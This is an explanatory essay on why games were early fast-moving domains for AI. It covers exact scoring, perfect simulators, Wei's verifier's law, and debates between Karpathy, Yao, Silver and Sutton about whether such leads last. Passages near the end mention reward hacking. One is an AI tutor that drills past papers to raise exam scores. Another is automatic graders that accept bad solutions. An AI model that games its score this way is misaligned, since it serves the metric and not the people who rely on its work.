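# Games and perfect simulators as the first fast-moving domains of AI, and whether such leads last

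## What games offered that most tasks do not

Games were among the first tasks at which computer programs overtook the best people. Researchers began writing programs for chess and checkers around 1950. By the end of the 1990s programs had won championship matches at both, and over the next two decades they did the same at Go and at complicated video games. For most of that time programs remained poor at things most adults find easy, such as holding a conversation or tidying a room. Part of the explanation is that games offered both an exact result and almost unlimited practice.

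Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, set out much of this in 1959, when no program could yet trouble a strong player. He had spent his spare time for some years on programs that learn, and he wanted a subject with fewer complications than a problem taken from life. He picked checkers over chess because its rules are simpler, which left him freer to study the learning. A suitable activity, he wrote, should meet five conditions:

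1. No known procedure guarantees a win or a draw. Samuel put a complete exploration of checkers at about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per nanosecond.
2. The activity has a definite goal, and at least one intermediate sign of progress towards it. In checkers the goal is to leave the opponent without a move, and the main sign is the number of pieces on each side.
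3. The rules are definite, and people know them.
4. A background of knowledge exists against which to test the program's progress.
5. Many people are familiar with the activity, so that they can make sense of what the program does. Samuel added that games against human opponents also help to convince people who doubt that machines can learn.

Arthur Samuel wrote that games satisfy the requirement of known rules, whereas "many problems of economic importance do not." He thought a program might work out unknown rules as part of its learning, but he preferred to leave that complication until later.

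Checkers no longer meets Samuel's condition about guarantees, because a Canadian team proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, as Plaat (2020) recounts in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs. The conditions about background knowledge and familiarity mostly make the researcher's work easier. The definite goal and rules matter far more, because a goal makes it possible to score attempts and rules make it possible to simulate them. In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei published a modern counterpart to Samuel's list.

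### Exact scores and free simulation

*Exact scoring* means that a rule, such as checkmate or a video game's points counter, settles how well an attempt went, without dispute and with almost no effort. *Free simulation* means that an attempt can be run and restarted in software as often as anyone wants, with very little computing. According to *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011), a computer could run roughly a couple of hundred games of Super Mario Bros a second, and millions a second for simple board games, so the only real limit was how long the player took to think.

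Julian Togelius turned to video games after finding robots too slow and unreliable for his experiments. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (Togelius, 2016) describes how he started a doctorate planning to build robots that learn from their mistakes. Each robot needed thousands of attempts at a task, at perhaps a few minutes an attempt, so even a simple experiment took several days. The robot usually broke down before the end, and if it didn't, its behaviour changed as the batteries ran low and the motors warmed up.

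A *perfect simulator* reproduces a task exactly, so practising in it is the same as practising the real task. The rules of chess, written as code, are a perfect simulator of chess. Simulating a robot arm in software avoids the breakdowns of a real one, but the code only approximates friction and wear, so a program that practises in it can learn habits that fail on the real arm.

*Verification* means finding out whether work is right or good, as distinct from producing it. Exact scoring is the easiest form of verification, but most everyday activities have nothing like it. Plaat contrasts games with preparing a meal, performing a dance or falling in love, where people leave the goals and rules largely implicit.

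Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of task.

| | Free simulation | No free simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact score** | Chess | Weather forecasting |
| **No exact score** | An open-ended sandbox game | Managing a team |

Chess has everything. A program can play against itself all night, and the rules settle every game.

A weather forecaster who predicts 12 degrees for noon tomorrow will know by lunchtime exactly how far off the forecast was, but nobody can rerun the day. Computer models only approximate the atmosphere, and the large ones take a lot of computing power. Forecasters can test a new method against decades of past weather, but the archive holds only one version of each day.

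Sandbox games have the opposite gap. In Minecraft, players build what they like out of blocks. The software is a perfect simulator because it is the game itself, but no rule in the game determines whether a program has built a handsome castle. A count of blocks placed would be exact, but a program could score well by piling blocks in a heap.

Managing a team is an *open-ended task*, meaning it has no complete rules, no agreed score and no exact simulator. A manager who reorganises a team in March may see some effect by December, mixed up with everything else that happened that year. Colleagues will disagree about whether the change worked, and nobody can replay the year without it.

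The grid also fits a comparison that Schaul and colleagues made for a different purpose. They listed the shortcomings of five alternatives to games as test beds for AI. They faulted physical robots for lacking both a natural score and speed. They faulted simulated robots and natural language on the score but not on speed. They faulted the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, on speed but not on the score, which seems generous because the result depends on the judge's opinion and takes up the judge's time. Theorem proving had neither fault, which puts it in the same cell as chess. Their complaints about it included that programs had had little success and that few outsiders could follow the work.

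Both players of a board game like chess or Go see the whole position at all times, a convenience that the grid leaves out. Game theorists call this perfect information. Quanta Magazine (2018) pointed out that a computer diagnosing an illness or conducting a business negotiation would not have it. Poker shows that hidden information is a separate difficulty. The game has an exact score and takes little computation to simulate, yet programs beat top professionals at it only about two decades after they had done so at chess.

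### Checking a result and checking a move

Games can be scored exactly once they are finished. In chess, a few lines of code can confirm checkmate, but usually nobody can say with certainty whether the loser's twelfth move was a good one.

Claude Shannon (1950) pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that chess involves no chance and hides nothing, so every position is either a forced win for one side or a draw with best play. For a given player, a position has the value +1 if that player can force a win, 0 if it is a draw and −1 if the opponent can force a win. A move is a mistake exactly when it lowers this value, for instance by turning a won position into a drawn one. No one has a practical way to compute the value in general, because following every line of play to its end would mean examining about 10^120 variations. Programs can look it up in complete tables only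 for endings with a handful of pieces left.

In Nim, a move is as easy to check as the final result. Two players take turns removing one or more matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon described the known test for a position. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one above another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose if the opponent plays correctly. For example, piles of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, which gives two ones in each column, so the player about to move is in a losing position. In chess, checkers and Go, only the result is easy to check.

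A program that learns from the results of games faces what Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), called the credit-assignment problem. A game may involve a vast number of decisions and produce only one result, so the program must work out which decisions led to it. Sharing the credit equally does not work well, because the same game can contain both good and bad moves. Riddle (1998), in a lecture note, gave the example of a player who opens with the best possible moves, blunders later and loses. Minsky quoted the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" carried enough information for a program to learn anything in a reasonable time.

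Samuel ran into this problem in practice. His program credited the positions that allowed a spectacular move, when it should have credited the quieter moves that set it up. He found a simple remedy that helped, but admitted that he had no precise one.

Minsky's most telling example came from programming rather than games. A researcher named Friedberg had a machine write random 64-instruction programs for a simulated computer, to do jobs such as combining two bits. Each program either worked or failed, and each success strengthened the individual instructions in it. Although the set-up had an exact score and easy simulation, the machine took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, since a program works because of groups of instructions acting together and the machine rewarded them one by one.

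The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview about rebuilding the Go program AlphaGo, describes the same problem in the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots. One attempt may run to more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments such models produce, and the training method has to identify which of them mattered.

The ease of simulating games offers a way around the obstacle. A program can play on from a position many times, trying different moves, and compare how often each leads to a win. The comparison is only as good as the simulated play, but it uses the results of many games to give a rough check on a single move. Weather forecasters and managers have no equivalent.

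### How programs choose moves and learn

Four techniques recur throughout the history of game-playing programs, and each requires an exact score, rules that a computer can run, or both.

*Search* means working out possible moves and replies ahead of time to choose a move. The opponent is usually assumed to pick the reply that is worst for the program, so the program chooses the move whose worst outcome is best. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, which lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6 to White after Black's best replies, so White plays the move worth +1. Search needs definite rules because the program must generate every future position itself.

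An *evaluation function* is a formula or network that estimates how good a position is before the game is over. Programs need one because they can rarely search to the end of the game. Shannon's example counted 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and the number of moves available. Deeper search can partly make up for weaker evaluation, and vice versa. Minsky reckoned that just counting pieces would produce a devastating game if a machine could look 20 levels ahead, but the largest computers of his day managed roughly six.

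*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2018) described it as an agent learning to make a sequence of decisions by interacting with its surroundings. Its appeal, as Minsky put it, is that the trainer needs to know only how to detect success or failure, not how to solve the problem. Michie (1963) studied the idea with noughts and crosses, where only the final outcome has a value.

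*Self-play* is training in which a program plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, as when Samuel set a changing version of his checkers program against a fixed one. It provides an opponent of about the right strength at any time, without the need to pay human players. It relies on two advantages that chess has, fast simulation to play the games quickly enough and an exact score to determine which copy won.

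### What it means to be ahead

Arguments about whether AI's lead in games has lasted often go wrong because "lead" has three meanings. It can mean that a program outperforms the best people at a task, that AI has progressed further on that task than on others, or that people hand over more of the work to machines on that task than on others.

AI's lead over the best people lasts as long as they keep losing to the best programs under fair conditions. It erodes if people catch up or find a reliable way to win. It can also reach a limit, as in checkers, where no program can do better than a draw against perfect play.

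AI's lead in games is relative to its progress on other tasks, so it can vanish as programs reach the same standing elsewhere, even if chess programs improve every year. Comparing tasks requires a common yardstick, usually the year in which programs passed the level of the best people. Games suit this yardstick unusually well. Chess players, for example, have Elo ratings, which are based on the results of games between pairs of players and which Plaat describes as running from about 800 for a beginner to 2400 for a professional. Nobody could confidently name such a year for managing a team, so any comparison with chess will be partly a matter of judgement.

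A task keeps its lead in delegation as long as people delegate a larger share of it than of other tasks. The lead shrinks if delegation grows faster elsewhere or if people take the work back. A task ought to be easier to delegate when its result is easy to check. Games are an unusual test of that idea, because most people who play them want to do the playing. Plaat notes that Go professionals study AlphaGo's games for ideas, but they still play themselves.

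Each date below marks a lead over people or the first serious step towards one. The Atari result was about learning to play at all, and the StarCraft II games were test matches. The dates come from Plaat, except the one for Dota 2. Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the checkers program Chinook, remarked that in Shannon's day it would have seemed unlikely that world-class programs for backgammon, checkers and chess were only 50 years off.

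| Game | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1992 | TD-Gammon reaches world-class play |
| Checkers | 1994 | Chinook becomes Man–Machine World Champion |
| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov |
| Atari | 2013 | A neural network learns games from the screen image |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| StarCraft II | 2018 | AlphaStar beats leading professionals |
| Dota 2 | 2019 | OpenAI Five beats the reigning world champions |

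## The view that checkable tasks lead and stay ahead

Jason Wei set out his counterpart to Samuel's list in a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He began by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, yet any user can quickly tell whether it works. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei's example is that anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is healthy.

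From this Wei, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, drew what he called the verifier's law. The ease of training an AI to do a task, he wrote, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". Five properties make a task verifiable in his sense:

1. Objective truth: people all agree on which solutions are good.
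2. Speed: checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions from worse to better, as well as separate right from wrong.

Four months later, in *Verifiability*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) reached much the same view by comparing AI with the arrival of computers. In the 1980s, he wrote, the best clue to whether a computer would take over a job was whether someone could spell the work out as fixed rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, it is whether the work is verifiable, because a machine can then "practice" it. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can always start), efficient (a great many attempts can run) and rewardable (an automated process scores each one).

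Wei's five properties all concern checking a solution, while two of Karpathy's three conditions concern attempting the task. Wei treated the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. This holds for a maths problem, where an attempt is only a piece of text, but less well for a robot that has to put a cup on a shelf. A camera can show within a second whether the cup is there, but every attempt takes real time and wears out the robot, as Togelius complained.

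### From cheap checking to a lasting gap

The argument starts from the fact that a machine can practise a checkable task unsupervised, by reinforcement learning, with the check supplying the reward.

The next premise is that large-scale practice produces skill. According to Wei, a network learns most when it can make a very large number of small adjustments, each based on a clear signal. He attributed AI's much faster progress in the digital world than in the physical one to speed of iteration. AI ordinarily also improves faster where there is more data to learn from, according to a summary of one of his talks, *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, but a single clear metric lets a program generate its own data, as in self-play. The resulting skill can also exceed human skill, a point that *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) makes about verifiable rewards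 in general, citing DeepMind's work on self-play.

AI has to improve some other way at tasks that are hard to check. Karpathy named imitation of people and spillover from other training, but had limited confidence in either. He wrote that the skill has to "fall out from neural net magic of generalization". Language models get most of their material for imitation in *pre-training*, when a network learns from a very large body of text before it is trained for a particular task. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most work this text contains descriptions and advice, but no record of the steps people took. He compares it to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

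People can also supply the missing score by rating a model's answers, but they disagree. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when raters' disagreement can't be eliminated, no checker that gives each answer one fixed verdict can be right every time. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) surveys other substitutes, such as using models to judge the judges, and concludes that none is yet nearly as reliable as running code to see if it works.

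On this view, the gap therefore reopens with each new model. Suppose a company pre-trains a language model that is better at both programming and legal strategy than the last one. The company can then train it further on millions of programming exercises with automatic tests, but it has nothing similar for legal strategy.

This last step holds only if practice at one task does little for the others. As evidence, Reed points to how companies build training environments. Mechanize, a firm that supplies them, describes each as a week's work by one engineer on a single failure observed in a leading model. If practice at one task helped with many others, companies would have less reason to address failures one at a time. The evidence is indirect, though, because a company might pay for targeted practice even if it also helped somewhat with other tasks.

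An easy check also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, from April 2026, Karpathy (2026) amended his account to "verifiable" plus "labs care". His example was that GPT-4 played chess much better than its predecessor, which he attributed to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had chosen to include in pre-training. Reed mentions language models that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose consistently at noughts and crosses, which is about as easy to check as any task.

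### Games and diets on Wei's list

| Property | Chess | Go | Atari game | Diet recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Yes, if points are the goal | Partly: people weigh health, cost and pleasure differently |
| Speed | Yes, once the game ends | Yes, once the game ends | Yes | No: years |
| Scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly: each diet needs its own volunteers |
| Low noise | Exact for the game, weak for any one move | Exact for the game, weak for any one move | Mostly | No: people differ, and stray from the diet |
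| Continuous reward | No: win, draw or loss | Barely: the margin in points misleads | Yes, though some games give points rarely | Yes: weight, or years of life |

Chess and Go do well on every row except the last two. The result comes only at the end, and it is the same for a brilliant win and a lucky one. Go also produces a margin in points, but a player who is ahead will often give up points to make the win safer, so a bigger margin doesn't always mean better play. Wei suggests averaging a yes-or-no check over many examples. In a game, that means using the share of wins over many plays, which is practical because the simulator takes little compute to run.

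Atari games usually hand out points along the way, so a program can learn from part of a game. But in some of them the points are sparse. In Montezuma's Revenge the player has to climb ladders and dodge a skull to reach a key before scoring anything, and a program that starts by pressing buttons at random may never get a first reward to learn from. (Karpathy has called the field's Atari years a misstep, but for reasons that have little to do with scoring.)

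Alperen Keles, who writes about software correctness, called winning or losing a game a "perfect oracle", meaning feedback that is always either "correct" or "incorrect". He thought such oracles were almost unknown outside games. He ranked proof-checking software a little lower because it cannot show, halfway through a proof, whether the user is on a good path, although chess doesn't show this halfway through a game either.

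Testing the diet is slow, noisy and hard to do at scale, but it gives a more finely graded score than chess does. It seems that some of these properties matter more than others, and that a graded score is of little use to a learner who has to wait years for it.

### Coming first and staying ahead

This view combines two claims. The weak claim is that AI gets good at checkable tasks sooner than at comparable tasks that nobody can check easily. The strong claim is that this lead lasts. Both compare AI's progress on checkable tasks with its own progress on other tasks, and someone can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one.

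If the weak claim is right, a ranking of tasks made in advance by how easy they are to check should roughly match the order in which AI masters them. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have published something close to such a ranking. They had language models score 17,951 tasks from a database of American occupations on eight dimensions, including the type of verification, how easily software can reproduce the setting and how dense the feedback is. Tasks that need a body, 43.9% of those scored, got zero. Data entry keyers scored highest, with 76 out of 100. Power plant operators and railroad conductors scored high although an earlier index of exposure to language models had ranked them low, while musicians and chief executives scored low although that index had ranked them high. The weak claim therefore implies that monitoring a power plant will be easier to automate than the earlier index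 suggested. The scores estimate how feasible training would be, and nobody has yet tested most of them by training a model.

The strong claim implies that the gap will be as wide in several years as it is now, or will close and open again. Reed expects something like this. He thinks even full automation of AI research would not quickly bring superhuman skill in other fields, because the data for practising them will appear only as people use AI in the economy. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead expects automated AI research to produce systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. If Patel is right, other tasks will trail checkable ones by only a few years, measured by when AI passes the best people. AI might still surpass them by a wider margin in mathematics, where it settled long-open problems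 in 2026.

It is less clear whether Wei and Karpathy support the weak claim or the strong one. Wei expected a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks, and Karpathy wrote that other tasks "lag by comparison", but neither said how long the lag would last. By April 2026 Karpathy was saying that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, which a panel of language models could judge. That view fits the weak claim better.

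A parallel argument concerns the work people delegate to AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, distinguishes the share of tasks that machines can do for less than a human wage from the share whose results people can afford to verify. The economists see the first share growing faster than the second. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, an account of the paper for MIT's business school, AI use has so far clustered where people can check the output quickly, as with summaries, images and code. People mostly check these by eye, which a training program cannot do, so a task can be among the first that people delegate without meeting Karpathy's conditions.

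### The charge of circularity

Wei's law covers tasks that are "possible to solve". Without an independent test of what is possible, a defender of the law can explain away any AI failure at a checkable task by saying the task was impossible.

Keles raised a hard case in a later post. A proposed list of prime factors is easy to check by multiplying them, and every whole number above 1 has prime factors, so a solution always exists. Yet he doubted that a model could learn to factor large numbers by practising, because a wrong answer doesn't show how wrong it is. In games and programming, a learner can compare two attempts and see which did better. He therefore amended the claim to say that AI's limit lies at "verifiable progress". Wei could answer that factoring lacks continuous reward, the fifth property on his list. Averaging cannot supply it here, because almost every guess at the factors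 of a very large number scores zero.

Wei also replies that his law makes no claim about how long AI would take to solve a problem. He said this in a version of his essay that compares the law with P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese blog post, reprints that version. Factoring is then no longer a counterexample, because a slow method exists, but a law with no time limit is very hard to refute. Wei also made a bolder forecast, that AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". People could test that forecast if they agreed in advance on what counts as solvable, for example that some person can already do it.

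His own example shows that whether a task meets the five properties can depend on its wording. Google's AlphaEvolve worked on finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size. A program can easily check that the 11 hexagons fit and that the outer one is smaller than the previous best, but it cannot so easily check that no smaller one exists. The task that meets the five properties is therefore beating the record, rather than finding the smallest possible hexagon.

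The other charge is that Wei drew his evidence from a skewed sample. He supported the law by noting that most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also observed that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains almost no hard-to-check tasks, so it cannot show that AI does worse on them.

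Better evidence requires grading the hard-to-check tasks by slower methods. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, did some of this in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on some other abilities remained exponential. These results support the claim that judgement lags, but they cover only a few tasks, and one round of testing cannot show whether the lag will last.

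High exam scores in fields whose work is hard to check show little about how well AI does that work, because an exam in law, for example, is a checkable stand-in for legal practice. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) grades fields by how hard their work is to check automatically. Models scored between about 68 and 81 in law, history, philosophy, economics and clinical decision support, where practice offers no automatic target. These scores are comparable to those in easily checked fields, so exam performance is not strictly proportional to checkability. But the scores reflect recall, and models scored 35 to 83 points lower on practical work in every field studied.

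### Making a task checkable beforehand

One objection is that most tasks are hard to check. Wei replied that people can make them easier to check by doing some work first, which he called front-loading. Checking answers to a competition maths problem takes effort until someone writes an answer key. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but a good set of test cases can check any number of programs. Preparation sometimes helps only in part. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would be enough to check many answers, but someone would still have to look up the obscure ones.

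Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* points out that an answer key works differently from the rules of chess. Sometimes the problem someone wants solved comes with a check, as when a programming job includes its tests. In other cases only the practice problems come with one, because people already know their answers. A model trained on old competition problems must then carry its skill over to new ones, where checking a bare answer can be almost as hard as finding it. This second kind of training relies on generalisation, which checkable tasks were supposed to avoid, though only between problems of a similar type.

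Automating the preparation would make it much cheaper. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes checkers for tasks that lack them. On all four benchmarks that score a result by running it, its checkers agreed with the official verdicts better than those from seven simpler set-ups. When they made mistakes on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, they mainly rejected correct solutions, while the official checkers more often accepted wrong ones. Both errors matter for training, because a model learns to avoid good work that is rejected and to repeat bad work that is accepted.

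If front-loading works widely, the strong claim loses much of its force, because any lagging task could catch up once someone paid for a checker. Reed thinks there are limits, and points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. He adds that some signals, such as whether customers will buy a new product, do not exist until people act, so preparation in a data centre cannot produce them. The diet is a milder case. Researchers could score each diet by a blood test after a month instead of waiting years, but the blood test would be a less reliable guide to health.

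## The view that success in games does not carry over by itself

Deep Blue was strong at chess but could not have played checkers, and AlphaGo was strong at Go but could not have played chess. Neither was useful for anything else. Wei's law is about how fast AI improves at a task, so it does not cover whether that improvement helps with other tasks.

People who have considered the question agree that success in games did not carry over to other domains by itself, but they draw different lessons. Karpathy thinks games were a detour, because agents first needed broad knowledge learned from human text. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think trial and error was the right method but games were too limited a setting for it.

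### Racing fruit flies

The complaint that games teach researchers little predates these arguments. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap to keep and breeds quickly. He meant that studying a small, manageable subject would teach researchers something about a much larger one. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", was disappointed by computer chess. In *AI as Sport*, published in Science a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, he compared it to a genetics in which everyone had spent the century breeding flies to race, which would have produced a little science and some very fast flies.

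Nathan Ensmenger, a historian of computing, argued in a 2012 article that the comparison between chess and the fruit fly was apt in a way its users had not intended, because the choice of chess shaped which questions AI researchers asked, as the choice of the fly had for geneticists. Programs met in regular tournaments, where the surest way to win was to search deeper on faster machines. Researchers in the 1970s therefore refined one kind of search and learned rather little about how people pick a move.

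*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a different account of Deep Blue's 1997 victory. Sutton wrote that most computer-chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. They took the loss badly, dismissing Deep Blue's method as brute force that was neither a general strategy nor the way people play. Sutton thought it was a general strategy, because search and learning both keep improving as computing gets cheaper. He saw the same pattern in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition, where statistical methods with more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

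McCarthy and Sutton could both be right, since McCarthy wanted chess to explain intelligence and Sutton wanted methods that work on other problems. Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, offers some evidence about the methods in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), which lists what AlphaGo's approach has achieved outside games. She puts the gains from a general version at about 4% in both video compression for YouTube and memory allocation on a chip. Versions specialised to a single problem brought improvements of 5 to 30% in areas such as chip layout, sorting routines and matrix multiplication. Each of these problems has a number to improve and software to practise in, so the gains show that the method carries over from one closed problem to another, but not that it carries over to work such as managing a team.

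### Games as a detour

Karpathy worked at OpenAI in its early years, when much of the company was training agents on games. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that the whole period had been "a misstep". He had wanted an AI more like an accountant, and could not see how games would lead to one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.)

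His own project, part of a larger OpenAI effort called Universe, was an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages. This was much closer to office work than Atari was, but it failed too. As in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that acted at random almost never earned a first reward.

Karpathy concluded that the agent lacked representations, ways of encoding what it sees so that the useful patterns stand out. An agent that already recognises a search box, and knows what people do with one, will sometimes book a flight and can improve from there. Companies now train computer-using agents on top of a language model for this reason. In Karpathy's view, the language model had to come first, and those who went straight to agents, himself included, were too early.

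Shunyu Yao, then a colleague of Wei's at OpenAI, generalized this in *The Second Half* (2025). Reinforcement learning has three ingredients: the algorithm, which is the rule that adjusts an agent after each reward; the environment, which is the world the agent acts in; and the priors, which are whatever the agent knew beforehand. Yao wrote that researchers had put most of their effort into the algorithm, while they treated the environment as given and started their agents with almost no priors. He thinks they should have reversed these priorities, with priors first and the algorithm last. OpenAI later took environments seriously, and its agents mastered Dota 2 and learned to control a robot hand. But they never came close to navigating the web, and an agent trained in one domain was no help in another.

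Yao's early work suggests that pre-training alone was not enough either. In 2019 he trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, further on text adventures, in which the player types commands such as "open chest 3 with key 1". The model needed millions of steps to improve at one game, and the improvement did not transfer to new ones. Yao found this odd, because people can usually play a new game passably on the first try.

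His explanation was that people can think between actions. A player who only picks commands has to find good ones by trial and error. But if the player can first reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that a weapon would help and that weapons tend to be in locked chests, they have a plan even in a game they have never seen. This reasoning relies on ordinary knowledge of dungeons and chests, which a language model acquires in pre-training.

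In theory, the freedom to think should make learning harder. Yao gave the example of choosing between two boxes, one empty and one holding $1 million, where the expected winnings are $500,000. If an unlimited number of empty boxes is added, the expected winnings drop to nothing. Thoughts are like the extra boxes because they are unlimited and bring no direct reward. Yao's informal answer, which he apologised for not being able to explain fully, was that a pre-trained model has met so many of these empty boxes that opening them prepares it to find the one with the money.

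By 2025, Yao wrote, a single recipe of pre-training, large scale and reasoning worked for software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, operating a computer and answering questions at length. A program can often check results in software, mathematics and computer use, and Yao gave no figures for the other two. His evidence therefore fits Wei's law about as well as it fits his own ranking. The two ideas are compatible, and Karpathy holds both, having published his essay on verifiability a month after the interview with Patel. Together, the two ideas imply that pre-training lets an agent get started on a task, and that how far it then improves with practice depends on how well its results can be checked.

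Patel put to Karpathy the argument he thought Sutton would make, that animals learn from what they see without any text to imitate, so AI should be able to do the same. Karpathy replied that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, a skill it can hardly have learned by trial and error. Evolution built the skill in, and he called pre-training a "crappy evolution", the practical substitute available to engineers. Patel was not fully convinced, because human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Evolution therefore seems to pass on a way of learning, whereas pre-training passes on knowledge.

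Karpathy said pre-training does two things: it stores facts, and it builds the machinery that lets a model pick up patterns from its input. He wanted to keep the machinery but discard many of the facts, which he suspected were holding models back on tasks unlike what is on the internet. This puts him nearer to Sutton than the word "misstep" suggests, although he still expects the machinery to come from human text.

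### The right method in too closed a world

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divided recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, agents learned by trial and error inside software, in games such as backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft II. In the era of human data, networks learned from what people had written. The era of experience, in which agents would learn mainly from the results of their own actions, was just beginning. TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* placed AlphaGo in the era of simulation, and credited GPT-3 with opening the era of human data and AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, with opening the era of experience in 2024.

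Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined, though they don't regard those agents as a mistake. A Go program only has to win, but someone who asks for help getting fit may want to lose weight, sleep better and avoid another knee injury, and may not know how to weigh these goals against each other.

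Language models crossed the gap between games and open-ended tasks by learning from human writing, which covers most subjects. Silver and Sutton think the field gained this breadth by giving up AI's ability to discover things for itself. AlphaZero, which learned from self-play alone, found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go, and Silver and Sutton doubt that a system trained to imitate people could have found them. They also think that having people rate a model's answers limits how good the model can become. If an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anybody has followed it, good advice that the expert underrates gets a low mark, and the assistant learns to stop giving it.

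Their alternative is what they call grounded rewards, signals that come from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity; a language tutor from exam results; and an agent looking for a stronger material from measurements of strength. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it was tasty. An expert's grade of the recipe on paper would not count, because the expert is judging the recipe before seeing its result.

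A remaining difficulty is that the user's goal is vague and there are many signals. Silver and Sutton sketch a second network that turns the signals into one score suited to the request. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and it would adjust the mixture according to how satisfied the user reported being. The system could then learn mostly on its own, with a little human feedback to guide it.

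The sketch gives an open-ended task only an inexact score, which leaves room for *reward hacking*, or earning a high score in a way that misses what the score was meant to measure. An AI Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results might drill its pupil on past papers and leave them unable to order lunch in Spanish. Silver and Sutton expect users to notice such failures and the score to change in response, much as people adjust the targets they set one another, but they admit that this is not guaranteed to work.

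An agent that learns from grounded rewards also loses the fast, plentiful practice that a simulator provides. A resting heart rate takes weeks to change, and each user can follow only one plan at a time. Silver and Sutton propose that the agent build a world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions, so that it can try out actions before taking them. This model is also a simulator, but an approximate one that the agent keeps correcting as real results come in.

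Silver and Sutton's paper offers limited evidence for its proposal. Its leading example of the new era is AlphaProof, which generated about 100 million proofs by interacting with a program that checks them. The checker gives a precise reward in a closed world, so the task is much closer to Go than to improving someone's fitness. The paper includes no example of an agent that had surpassed experts at an open-ended task by learning from real-world signals.

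### Silver and Sutton since 2025

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to start a company in London called Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round ever for a European start-up. By September it had named six more "cofounders", four of them from DeepMind, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Three of the four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program.

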